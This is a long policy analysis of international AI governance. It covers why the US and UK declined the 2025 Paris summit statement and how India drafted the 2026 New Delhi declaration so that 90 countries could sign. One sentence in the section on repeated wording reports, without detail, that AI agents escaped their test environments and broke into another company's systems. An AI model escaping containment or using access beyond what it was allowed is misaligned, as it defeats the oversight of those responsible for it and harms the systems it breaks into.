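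China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) warned that AI must not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". He was addressing a group on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, data and computing power to use AI. China leads the group with Zambia, and nearly 200 representatives of UN members have attended its workshops in China. The policy fits China's principles, but it also serves China's interests, because developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly and officials who train on Chinese systems may later buy them.

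But China has also built an institution outside the UN. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues summarise a meeting where experts noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and doubted that it involved clear commitments. Ma had said that China expected the organisation and the UN dialogue to reinforce each other. If the organisation starts setting its own standards, China will find it harder to argue that the UN is the main channel.

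The EU defends common rules and stresses independent science. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and several other countries, told the General Assembly that the panel's independence "will be essential to its legitimacy". At the Geneva dialogue, the European Commission's representative warned against a race to the bottom, in which countries weaken their rules to attract companies. France's foreign minister went further at the Security Council in September 2026, urging states to write rules together within the UN.

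European governments have a commercial reason to want this, since the EU's AI Act binds companies that operate there, while competitors elsewhere may face no similar law. They have also felt the pressure they warn about, and in 2026 the EU postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

### Access and a seat at the table

Developing countries want access to AI and a say in its rules. At the General Assembly in September 2026, Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wanted rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo linked AI to their critical minerals, which the hardware industry needs and may give them some bargaining power.

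Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the more than 1,500 written submissions sent to organisers before the Geneva dialogue. Most other groups put safety first. A declaration that opens with risks and leaves capacity-building to a closing paragraph therefore reverses the order governments prefer.

The American offer meets the demand for access but not the demand for a seat in governance. Kratsios promised public finance, exports and technical volunteers, and told partners that American companies would build infrastructure for them: "They build it; it's yours." For a government that needs working systems soon, this may be worth more than a place in a UN debate, because the UN has no chips to provide.

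Countries that rely on a foreign supplier for AI models could lose access if the supplier changes its mind. In summer 2026 the American government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Afterwards, many members of an American-led technology partnership wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to frontier models, according to experts whose views Tanner and colleagues summarise. A seat at the UN would have given those countries a place to object together, though it would not have forced the United States to release the model.

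Developing countries disagree about what kind of AI governance they want. Türkiye's president has called for a UN convention on AI, which would be binding, while India emphasises each country's right to develop its own models. The phrase "inclusive governance" is vague enough for both to accept, and a more precise one would probably lose the support of one of them.

### Does repeated wording become an institution?

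One argument that these clauses are harmless is that governments can limit what they consent to. In April 2025, the UN General Assembly voted on a UN decade for planting forests. Peru had reservations but voted in favour, explaining that its vote did not necessarily imply active support or new obligations. A government could similarly sign a summit declaration and publish its own interpretation of it.

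The United States cast the only vote against that resolution, which passed with 155 in favour. Its delegate called the development goals "soft global governance" and said his government would "no longer reaffirm them as a matter of course". A month earlier he had objected similarly to the goals despite their "neutral language", Global News reported. On this view, goals gain authority because governments keep repeating them, so a government that disagrees with them has to stop reaffirming them.

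The history of the UN panel on AI partly supports the American view. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the "direct product" of a recommendation by an advisory group to the UN Secretary-General. Governments included the idea in the Global Digital Compact in 2024, the Paris signatories repeated it in February 2025, and by February 2026 the panel had 40 members. Spain's delegate, who had helped negotiate the founding resolution, said its words "come to life today".

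However, the Paris statement was probably not an important step here, since the panel and the dialogue were created even though the United States had refused to sign it. Earlier wording gave supporters an argument at each stage, but the General Assembly still had to take new decisions to create the panel and appoint its members. Repeating wording from one declaration to the next is also not always necessary. China proposed its cooperation organisation in July 2025 and had 29 signatures a year later, without first using the summit declarations to build support for it.

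The new UN bodies are also weak. The panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations in their first report, and the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. The panel can still influence what governments discuss. Shortly before the Security Council met in September 2026, the panel published an account of how OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

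If repetition gives wording authority, that applies to sovereignty clauses too. Ninety countries have now endorsed the phrase "respecting national sovereignty", and a government that opposes a UN convention can quote it as agreed language. Such a convention would in any case bind only the states that ratified it. The United States could stay out, but its companies would still have to follow the resulting national laws wherever they did business.

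## Why the United States and United Kingdom did not sign in Paris in 2025

Neither government told reporters which words in the Paris statement it could not accept. The United States gave no official reason on the day, and the United Kingdom gave reasons without citing particular passages. The evidence for their objections consists of a speech by the American vice-president, a few anonymous remarks, a series of short British statements, and the record of what both governments later accepted or rejected.

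### From the leak to the closing day

In the week before the summit, Transformer published the draft of 30 January and warned that its focus on "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability" might keep the Trump administration from signing. Herbie Bradley, a former UK AI Safety Institute employee who had criticised the draft, thought that signing it would not be in the new administration's interests. He added that if the United States declined, the UK "should strongly consider also declining to sign".

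The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not attend the Paris summit, citing domestic priorities, and sent his technology secretary, Peter Kyle. International Intrigue, which had a writer there, reported a rumour that Starmer cancelled because the leak had exposed a split between Washington and Europe, but offered no evidence.

When the summit opened on Monday 10 February, delegates were already talking about the leaked text, according to RUSI. Later that day, The Times reported that the United States wanted no mention of existential risk, environmental impacts or the United Nations. Vice-president JD Vance spoke on Tuesday morning but did not stay to hear the next speaker, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, as CSIS notes.

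That afternoon, news outlets reported that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had signed. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) noted that neither country had immediately explained why, and that the Élysée thought more countries might still join. Reporters did not yet have the statement's final wording, so some based their descriptions of it on the leak.

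If The Times was right, the Americans had raised their objections at least a day before Vance spoke. His speech is therefore better evidence of the administration's general outlook than of how it reached its decision.

### What Vance said

According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance began by saying he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He then said that American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free from "ideological bias", and that the administration would pursue AI growth that benefits workers.

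US Vice President JD Vance attacked two European laws by name: the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Both bind American companies that operate in Europe. Neither law appears in the Paris statement, and Vance named none of the statement's clauses.

Some of what Vance said in Paris was close to the statement. He promised that American workers would benefit from AI, and the signatories wanted AI that "positively shapes the future of work". Like the signatories, who wanted to avoid market concentration, he warned against letting "massive players" dominate. He also called for "international regulatory regimes", provided that they foster AI instead of strangling it. Kratsios went further in New Delhi a year later, when he announced a total rejection of global governance.

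US Vice President JD Vance's preference for opportunity over safety did not set him far apart from the summit's hosts. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) found that the summit as a whole had shifted its attention from safety to competition and growth. Vance's preference alone therefore cannot explain why the United States refused to sign a declaration with very little about safety in it.

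The speech conflicts with the statement more clearly in other places:

- Vance complained about the policing of "so-called misinformation" and defended adults' access to opinions that a government considers false. The signatories promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity".
- He said that governments, companies and charities had used AI to push "ahistorical social agendas", and gave the example of image generators that showed George Washington as black. The signatories praised diversity and inclusion, though they meant other things by those words.
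- He accused friendly countries of "chasing reliable power out of their nations", while the signatories wanted AI to be sustainable.
- He warned against partnerships with authoritarian regimes. In the copy of the statement that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February, the participants looked forward to the 2025 World AI Conference, which takes place in Shanghai, as an occasion to follow up on their commitments.

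The published accounts of American objections do not mention the passages on information integrity or the Shanghai conference, though an American official who read the text with Vance's views in mind would probably have disliked both. The UN and other multilateral institutions figure prominently in the press reports, but none of Vance's four points concerned them.

### The objections that reporters attributed to Washington

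The Financial Times had the best-placed source, an official who had been present for talks on the text. The official said that language around multilateralism had put the United States off, according to the newspaper's report, which Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* reproduces. The newspaper gave the priority on "international governance" as an example. The official was in a position to hear the Americans' objections, but worked for a country that signed and so had some interest in blaming their attitude to cooperation rather than the hosts' drafting.

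According to the summary in heise online's *AI summit in Paris*, Politico reported a different reason, which was that wording on the sustainable and inclusive use of AI was the obstacle for Washington. The summary does not identify Politico's source.

CSIS combines the two explanations, writing that the United States "reportedly chafed" at too much multilateralism and at references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. "Reportedly" suggests that CSIS was summarising press coverage, so its list should not count as separate confirmation.

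| Subject | Reports that name it as an American objection | Present in the final text? |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral governance or the UN | Financial Times, The Times, CSIS | Yes |
| Environment or sustainability | Politico, The Times, CSIS | Yes |
| Inclusivity | Politico, CSIS | Yes |
| Diversity | CSIS | Yes |
| Existential risk | The Times | No |

The evidence is strongest for the first two subjects, since two news outlets separately reported each one. Existential risk can hardly have caused the refusal, because the text already matched what the Americans reportedly wanted on this point.

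It is harder to judge whether the wording on inclusivity and diversity contributed to the US refusal. Transformer had picked out that wording before the summit, and RUSI afterwards described it only as a reason people "widely speculated" about. Some of the later reporting may repeat what everybody in Paris expected. But the expectation was reasonable, given the administration's January orders against diversity programmes and its later objections at the UN.

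### What the British government said

The British explanation changed during 11 February. In an early version of BBC News' *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* (2025), Downing Street said only that it "hadn't been able to agree all parts of the leaders' declaration" and would sign only what was in the national interest. The AI minister, Feryal Clark, similarly told MLex that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with".

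A later version of the BBC News story gives the reasons that ministers have used ever since. The British government "agreed with much" of the text but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". BusinessCloud quotes another explanation, that the statement did not reflect British policy positions "on opportunity and security".

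One person "close to the British government" told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive". This is hard to reconcile with the official complaint that the text was unclear and avoided hard questions, which suggests that it required too little of its signatories. Both complaints could apply to the promise to "align" governance efforts, which is vague and could be restrictive if other countries read it broadly. But the person may not have been an official, and the newspaper quotes only the words "too restrictive".

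The official complaints describe the text fairly, since the signatories named no coordinator for international governance and said almost nothing about national security. RUSI quotes Kyle's earlier warning that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". His government renamed its AI Safety Institute days after the summit, which fits the same concern with security.

The statement neglected a real United Kingdom policy, so the official reasons for not signing were plausible, but they may not have been decisive. France, Germany and Japan had joined the United Kingdom in warning of severe risks at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, and they signed the Paris text even though it dropped those warnings.

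The British government also said it had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, which makes a general quarrel with the French hosts unlikely.

### Questions in Parliament

Members of the House of Lords tried for months to get a more exact answer. The day after the summit, one asked whether the government intended to suggest amendments to the declaration. Lord Vallance, a minister, replied on 26 February that the UK had worked "incredibly closely with the French team", then repeated the official reasons, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. In March, Clark added in another written answer on the same site that the UK had "worked hard to agree text" that would balance opportunity with security.

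Clark's answer shows that the government negotiated over the wording and did not get all it wanted. The answer does not include the British negotiators' proposals.

On 29 April the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove. Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records that Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details". Ministers had complained of too little clarity and too little on security, so if these were the only reasons, he would naturally have replied that the problem was missing words. He did not correct her, though he may not have noticed the difference when answering on the spot.

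In July a culture minister, Baroness Twycross, answered the same question from another peer. She again wrote that the government agreed with much of the text, and then cited the lack of practical clarity on global governance (Twycross, 2025). The explanation had not changed in five months, but this is weak evidence that it was complete, because departments reuse approved answers.

### Reactions in Britain

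British critics of the decision disagreed about whether the statement itself was good. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought that refusing to sign risked the country's "hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI. The charity titled its press release *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025).

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, criticised the UK government and the declaration. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, told BBC News that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Its director, Gaia Marcus, complained in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that the declaration did not build on earlier safety commitments and provided no tools to hold technology companies accountable. The government had made a similar complaint, that the declaration avoided harder questions.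 According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it considered vague and unambitious.

UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the UK's refusal to sign, but for reasons the government had not given. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, questioned how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's growing need for energy, and hoped to keep "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". The government had just said it had signed a separate agreement on sustainability, and it denied that its decision had anything to do with the United States.

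Others thought the declaration was less important than the dispute made it seem. Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the professional body for IT, cited a survey in which 88% of technology experts wanted the UK to lead on global ethical standards, but did not say whether it should do so through a declaration. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital cared more about the sustainability coalition and Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI. He thought the events that matter are those that lead to "institutions, money, change and delivery". His view supports the government's claim that it had not withdrawn from cooperation, at least on the projects it had joined.

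Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data found the American refusal unsurprising, but could not tell whether the British objected to anything in the text or were "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors", a suspicion many others shared.

### What each explanation predicts

Even if nobody has documented why a government refused to sign, we can test possible motives against its later behaviour. For example, we would expect a government that objected only to particular wording to drop its objection once that wording was removed, and one that disliked all AI declarations to keep objecting.

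| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| US: objection to the wording | It signs a text without the disputed passages | It signed in New Delhi |
| US: the new administration's general policy | It rejects similar wording in other forums | It did so at the UN in 2025 |
| US: lack of time | It joins once officials have studied the text | It is not on the corrected Paris list |
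| UK: the official reasons | It refuses other texts with little on governance or national security | It signed in New Delhi |
| UK: alignment with Washington | It makes the same choice as the United States | It did in New Delhi, but not at the UN |
| UK: its own policy of promoting growth | It signs texts that favour adoption and contain few restrictions | It signed in New Delhi |

For the United States, wording and general policy are hardly competing explanations, because a government that opposes UN involvement in AI, climate commitments and diversity programmes will object to phrases about them. The US signature in New Delhi shows that the administration did not refuse AI declarations as a matter of principle. Its reported demands in Paris also suggest that it considered signing a revised text, since it would have had little reason to ask for changes to a declaration it was certain to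 reject.

However, the New Delhi signature cannot show which Paris phrase mattered most, because India had removed nearly all of the disputed passages at once, and the host, the date and American policy had also changed.

Lack of time is a more plausible explanation for the American refusal to sign than for the British one. The Trump administration had been in office for 22 days when the summit closed, and Vance told the summit that the administration was still developing its AI action plan, which came out in July. An administration without a settled policy can reasonably avoid endorsing someone else's. Trump's officials had also inherited a nearly finished text, although Worldcrunch called the Paris statement the first international document drafted since his return.

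But countries could sign late. Cambodia joined after the first Paris list appeared, and New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration eleven months late, so the United States could also have signed later. A shortage of time helps explain why the American objections came so late, but not why the United States kept refusing. It does not explain the British decision at all, because Starmer's government had been in office for seven months and by its own account worked closely with the French.

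Taken literally, the official British reasons for not signing in Paris are hard to reconcile with the United Kingdom's signing of the New Delhi declaration. That declaration has no clause on global governance, and its one sentence on "security aspects" does not address national security. A defender could fairly reply that silence on governance is better than an unclear promise, because it commits the signatory to nothing. But the United Kingdom had also complained that the Paris text did too little on national security, and the New Delhi text did hardly more. The signature was unlikely to be an oversight, since the government's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had been at the New Delhi summit, as the chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights mentioned when questioning him.

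The government's record elsewhere also suggests that its complaint about "global governance" was not about international rules in general. Five months before the Paris summit, it had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Signing a treaty is a larger step than endorsing a summit statement, even if ratification never follows. A peer was still asking when the government would ratify the convention in June 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

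British domestic policy explains part of the decision. *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, a commentary from Queen Mary University of London, notes that many people saw the refusal as a reversal, since the Labour party had earlier planned to regulate AI. By February 2025 the government was emphasising growth, and a government with that priority might call the text "too restrictive". Yet other governments with the same priority signed, including France, which used the summit to announce €109 billion of AI investment. A pro-growth policy could make the United Kingdom less enthusiastic about the statement, but it does not by itself explain why the country was one of the few prominent ones not to sign.

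The remaining possible explanation is that the UK wanted to align with Washington. A Downing Street spokesperson denied this, saying, "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". The denial is weak evidence either way, because a government would issue it whether or not it was true. Heise online mentions reports that London thought a joint declaration made sense only if the United States, as the leading AI nation, supported it too. MLex noted speculation that the UK sided with the Americans to encourage further engagement. Tasioulas and colleagues think the refusal reflected both strategic alignment and an existing preference for lighter rules than the EU's.

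The timing gave the UK a motive not to sign. President Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium that would also affect the UK, and BBC News understood that the UK would not retaliate immediately, as it was trying to stay on good terms with both the United States and the EU. Not signing had few consequences, since the statement was not binding, and it meant that the United States was not the only major Western power missing from the list of signatories.

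The United Kingdom does not always align with the United States. It said it had signed the Paris agreement on sustainability, which the United States had not endorsed. Later in 2025, the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the country had so far resisted American pressure to drop its digital services tax, which falls mainly on American companies. In February 2026, when the United States and Paraguay voted against the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, the United Kingdom did not join them. These cases suggest that if the United Kingdom did make a concession in Paris, it chose one that was highly visible but gave up little.

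The evidence suggests that the British government had mixed motives. It had real objections to the weak text, but it would probably have signed anyway if the United States had, as it did with an even weaker text in New Delhi. The two countries made the same choice on all five summit declarations from 2023 to 2026. Four of those matches are weak evidence of American influence, because most participants signed those texts. Paris was the only summit where the United Kingdom had to choose between the United States and nearly all of its other close allies.

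## How the New Delhi text of 2026 was written so that nearly everyone could sign

India persuaded 90 countries to endorse the New Delhi declaration, including the United States and the United Kingdom, whose refusals to sign had overshadowed the Paris summit. The declaration covers the subjects governments wanted included, such as access to AI, jobs and energy, but attaches no duty or deadline to any of them.

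### What changed after 10 February

The final text, as India's Ministry of External Affairs published it, is nearly identical to the draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February 2026. Apart from the names at the end, there are only three kinds of difference:

- The final version corrects the language. "Complimentarily" became "complementarity", "we will work to fostering" became "we will work to foster", "centered" got its British spelling, and one sentence gained a comma.
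- The draft had a blank for the number of countries taking part. The final version refers simply to participants "from countries and international organizations".
- The heading above the list of names, "Endorsing countries", now covers international organisations too.

Whether or not this was intended, dropping the number allowed India to keep adding signatories for days without changing the text. The Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), a note of 13 February, still contains the language errors, so the corrections came in the final week.

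Any real bargaining must therefore have ended by 10 February. The Council's copy is labelled "revised", so there was at least one earlier draft, but none has become public. The EU had little time to influence the text. The Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), an entry in a register of EU documents, is dated 15 January and concerns a meeting on 22 January, 19 days before the revised draft. The Council had authorised negotiations for the Paris summit more than two months in advance.

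The best evidence of India's earlier aims is an interview with S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's IT ministry, on 8 December 2025. In CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), he said that a leaders' declaration would be an important outcome and that India had "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety". This shift away from safety, the biggest difference from the Bletchley Park text, was thus already the host's own policy two months before the summit.

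Krishnan also named several aims that are missing from the declaration: containing AI's negative effects, avoiding too much dependence on "any one geography" for technology, and including women and people with disabilities. The closest wording in the declaration is "resilient AI ecosystems" and "all sections of society". Krishnan gave the summit's theme as people, planet and progress, which the organisers called the three Sutras. The declaration mentions "the three Sutras" without listing them, so the word "planet", which was in the title of the Paris statement, does not appear.

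According to Krishnan, India had been talking to American officials "at multiple levels" by then, so the Americans had a chance to object early. In Paris, they reportedly objected when the text was almost finished. Nobody has published what the Americans asked for in these talks, and India may never have put these aims into a draft.

### Twenty-nine sentences and two promises

The declaration has 29 sentences, and governments promise to do something in only two of them. In the preamble they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. At the end they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". "Committed" is usually one of the strongest words in a declaration, but here governments commit only to advancing aspirations, which they merely "look forward to" turning into concrete actions.

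The rest consists of general beliefs and acknowledgements. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, "take note" six times and "non-binding" three times. Seven sections cover the summit's seven themes, and each presents at least one initiative that the working groups had prepared.

| Theme | Initiative | What governments do with it | How the text describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Take note of it | Voluntary and non-binding |
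| Economic growth | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses of AI | Take note of it | Voluntary |
| Security and trust | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | Recognise its development | Voluntary and non-binding |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Take note of it | Voluntary and collaborative |
| Social empowerment | Platform for exchanging knowledge | Take note of its development | Voluntary and collaborative |
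| Skills | Guiding principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook | Take note of them | Voluntary (the principles) |
| Resilience and efficiency | Guiding principles on efficient AI | Recognise that they "would guide us" | Voluntary |
| Resilience and efficiency | Playbook on AI infrastructure | Take note of it | "a reference resource" |

In the text, governments do not adopt, endorse or join any of the initiatives. The words "adopt" and "adoption" occur seven times, but never about an initiative. The wording on efficient AI is the firmest in the table because "us" means the signatories. Even there, the drafters wrote "would" instead of "will" and put "Voluntary" in the title of the principles.

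In the science section, governments recognise that removing barriers to research facilities can help scientists use AI and that international collaboration can bring in expertise from elsewhere. They then take note of a voluntary network of institutions. A government can sign this without removing a barrier, paying for anything or letting its own institutes take part. It accepts only that the network exists and that research benefits from good facilities, which nobody disputes.

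Where governments do disagree, the drafters added words that give each side something to point to:

- Open-source AI "and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" can help spread the technology. A country whose companies keep their models closed can call those models accessible, or decide that openness is not appropriate.
- Governments recognise the importance of "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". European officials can see their AI Act in that phrase, and American officials can see the lighter rules they prefer.
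- The text twice pairs international cooperation with a "multistakeholder" approach, which covers both states that want to negotiate among themselves and those that want companies and campaigners in the room.

"National sovereignty" similarly has several meanings. Besides the American and Chinese ones, *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, found an Indian meaning (building the country's own capability) and a French one (autonomy from concentrated technological power).

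Governments object to a word mostly because of what it would require someone to do. The New Delhi text's phrase on policy frameworks ends with "throughout the AI's lifecycle". Two months earlier, at the UN Environment Assembly, Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates had tried to delete the word "lifecycle" from a request for a study of AI's environmental impact. All three signed in New Delhi, where the word appears in a general remark about the public interest that doesn't call for a study.

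### Paris wording beside New Delhi wording

The New Delhi text covers many of the same topics as the Paris statement, so comparing the two shows what governments that disliked the Paris wording no longer had to accept. The Paris phrases in the table come from Computer Weekly's quotations and summaries of the statement.

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | What an objector no longer has to accept |
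|---|---|---|---|
| What good AI is like | "human rights-based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" | "secure, trustworthy and robust" | Human rights and ethics as tests of an AI system |
| What governments should discuss together | A "global reflection" on safety, sustainable development, international law and other topics | "shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty" | An agreed agenda that includes international law |
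| Work | AI that shapes labour markets "positively" | Help for workers to learn new skills | The idea that governments should steer how employers use AI |
| Market power | Avoiding market concentration | Making AI resources more affordable and accessible | Any suggestion that a few companies have too much power |

In the last two rows, the New Delhi text keeps the subject but changes the problem, a subtler technique than deletion. The concern in Paris was AI's effect on jobs, while in New Delhi it is whether workers have the right skills. Likewise, a shortage of affordable AI replaces the dominance of a few suppliers as the problem, although the two are connected. Nolan criticises the declaration for sidestepping the concentration of computing power, data and know-how in a few countries and companies.

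India also left out the promises about UN bodies and the words "inclusive", "risk" and "safety", and reduced the environmental wording to a sentence on efficiency and resources. The text dropped or greatly weakened every subject that reporters had listed as an American objection in Paris.

These omissions suited other governments besides Washington. Russia and Iran, which are not on the Paris list, both signed the New Delhi text, which does not mention human rights. China had signed the Paris wording, so it evidently did not need the change. The EU signed even though the text left out several phrases it had defended elsewhere.

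### A day's delay to gather names

The text is dated 19 February, but journalists expected it on 20 February. That day India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters there was "huge consensus" but would not give details. He had more than 70 signatories and hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026).

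The statement did not come out until Saturday evening, and more countries joined over the following days. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) repeats the Indian government's explanation that it had waited a day to get as many signatories as possible.

The drafts support India's explanation, though a host whose negotiations were failing might have given the same one. The wording had hardly changed since 10 February, so India was using the delay to collect signatures, not to rewrite the text. Somebody may still have asked for a change and been refused. MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) shows that journalists had a draft by Friday evening, which would have made a late change easy to spot.

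Countries did not need a strong presence at the summit to sign. China was "all but absent" (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*), partly because the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, but it signed despite its rivalry with India. Among India's neighbours, Bangladesh, Bhutan, Myanmar, Nepal, Sri Lanka and the Maldives also signed. Pakistan did not, though this may have more to do with its relations with India than with any clause.

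### The American speech and the American signature

On the Friday, while India was still collecting signatures, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said in a speech, "We totally reject global governance of AI". He also told other governments that putting their own people first did not mean joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed their self-determination. A day later, the United States was listed as a signatory of the declaration, which was voluntary and contained almost no promises.

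Kratsios's speech is compatible with the signature because the declaration does not contain the word "governance" and creates no body with governing powers. Much of the declaration's vocabulary is also close to that of the speech. Kratsios called adoption "the critical bottleneck" and announced work on "industry-led" standards for AI agents, while the declaration favours "wide-scale adoption" and "industry-led voluntary measures".

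He called the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact" "clearly a positive development", but wondered whether it was more than cosmetic. He complained mainly about the UN's dialogue on AI governance, which he thought maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". The Paris signatories had promised to help start that dialogue, but the New Delhi text does not mention it.

European officials described the same text in nearly opposite terms. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), published on the day of Kratsios's speech, presented the EU's endorsement as part of its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". Both sides could defend signing at home because the declaration neither strengthens global governance nor rejects it.

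### Why the United States signed

The American government has not published a reason for signing. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) covers the speech, the delegation and new programmes to finance exports, but does not mention the declaration. The White House document came out before the final text, so the omission proves little. There are three main explanations, which may all be partly true.

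The changed wording is the best supported of these explanations. The American delegation did not have to accept any of the passages it had reportedly opposed in Paris, and the declaration promoted the use of AI in more countries, which the delegation wanted. Brookings suggests that the signature may also show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even while Washington opposes binding rules and new international bodies. That is plausible, but one signature on such an undemanding text is weak evidence of a general policy.

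America's relations with India probably helped. On the same Friday, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw, the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, and the State Department's Jacob Helberg attended the signing.

Nolan describes India's decision to join the American project as a sign that relations had warmed significantly after friction over India's purchases of Russian oil. Dawn reports that the two governments also issued a bilateral declaration that day, promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly" to business and new ideas. The United States could put its real preferences into that text and accept a blander one for the summit. Refusing to sign India's declaration would also have been awkward after India had joined the American project.

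However, friendly relations cannot be the whole explanation. France is an American ally, yet the United States was willing to embarrass it in Paris. Relations between Washington and New Delhi were not entirely friendly either. The Week's *Inward-looking trade approach likely to persist beyond Trump* (2026) describes the American delegation as relatively modest and mentions unsettled questions over tariffs. No published account shows that the two governments traded the signature for anything.

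The third explanation is that signing had almost no consequences. This is weak on its own, because the Paris statement created no legal duties either. But signing in Paris would have tied the US administration politically to UN bodies it opposed, while the New Delhi text contained hardly a sentence that critics could quote against it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that so few countries build frontier AI that "there isn't any forcing function" for a global conversation. On that view, the United States had little to gain from bargaining over the declaration or to fear from signing it.

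The wording made the text easy to sign, so the wording and the ease of signing are one explanation. Relations with India may have made the United States want to sign a text that it could already accept.

### Does wide support show that the text is empty?

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told AFP that the wide endorsement of the New Delhi text, especially by the United States, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and not one that "meaningfully protects the public", according to Dawn.

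Wide support alone does not prove that the New Delhi text was written so that nearly everyone could sign. The United States and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. Many governments also had reasons to like the New Delhi text, since it put access to AI first. But Kak's description of "generic voluntary promises" is accurate, and if anything generous, because the text contains so few promises.

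Other critics focused on omissions. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticises the declaration for stating principles without accountability mechanisms, and calls for the UN dialogue to produce measurable indicators and transparency protocols. Indicators would have made the text more useful, but they would probably also have shortened the list of signatories, because a government can fail to meet one.

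The vague wording also made it easy to describe the declaration as stronger than it is. In NDTV's *We Democratised AI*, Krishnan said India expected signatories to follow the guidelines they had agreed on, although they had only taken note of them. In the same report, Vaishnaw said "safety and trust were at the centrestage". Nolan wrote that the declaration aims to ensure ethical safeguards and transparency, but the text contains neither "ethical" nor "transparency".

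Defenders of the text stress how hard it had become to reach any agreement. Isabella Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House told Perrigo that the core problem was getting countries and companies "around the same table" despite competition and fragmented politics. By that standard, India did well. Russia and Ukraine both signed, as did Iran and Israel, and the United States and China. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) called the result a "diplomatic victory".

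Some defenders also liked the content. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the summit established the spread of AI and its effects on development as legitimate bases for cooperation, rather than secondary matters to take up after safety. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing start-up, welcomed a summit at which it was "credible to talk about happiness, welfare, and flourishing". These arguments fairly answer the complaint that a declaration that leaves out risks has no substance. They answer DFRLab less well, because governments can measure access to AI as well as risk, and the signatories set no target for either.

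The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the harshest critics of the Paris summit, was milder this time. Dawn quotes him as calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and saying the most important thing was "that there are any commitments at all". He may have meant the companies' voluntary promises, since Nolan reports a very similar remark about those. He told her he hoped they would start a process leading to binding agreements.

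The argument for keeping every major power in one process assumes that a process exists, but the declaration has no timetable, no reporting and no mention of a next summit. Signing the same text also did little for relations between the signatories. Iran, Israel and the United States had all endorsed the declaration when, on 28 February, a week after India published it, an Israeli airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader during what Arab News describes as a US-Israeli attack.

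## Objections in UN resolutions and military AI declarations

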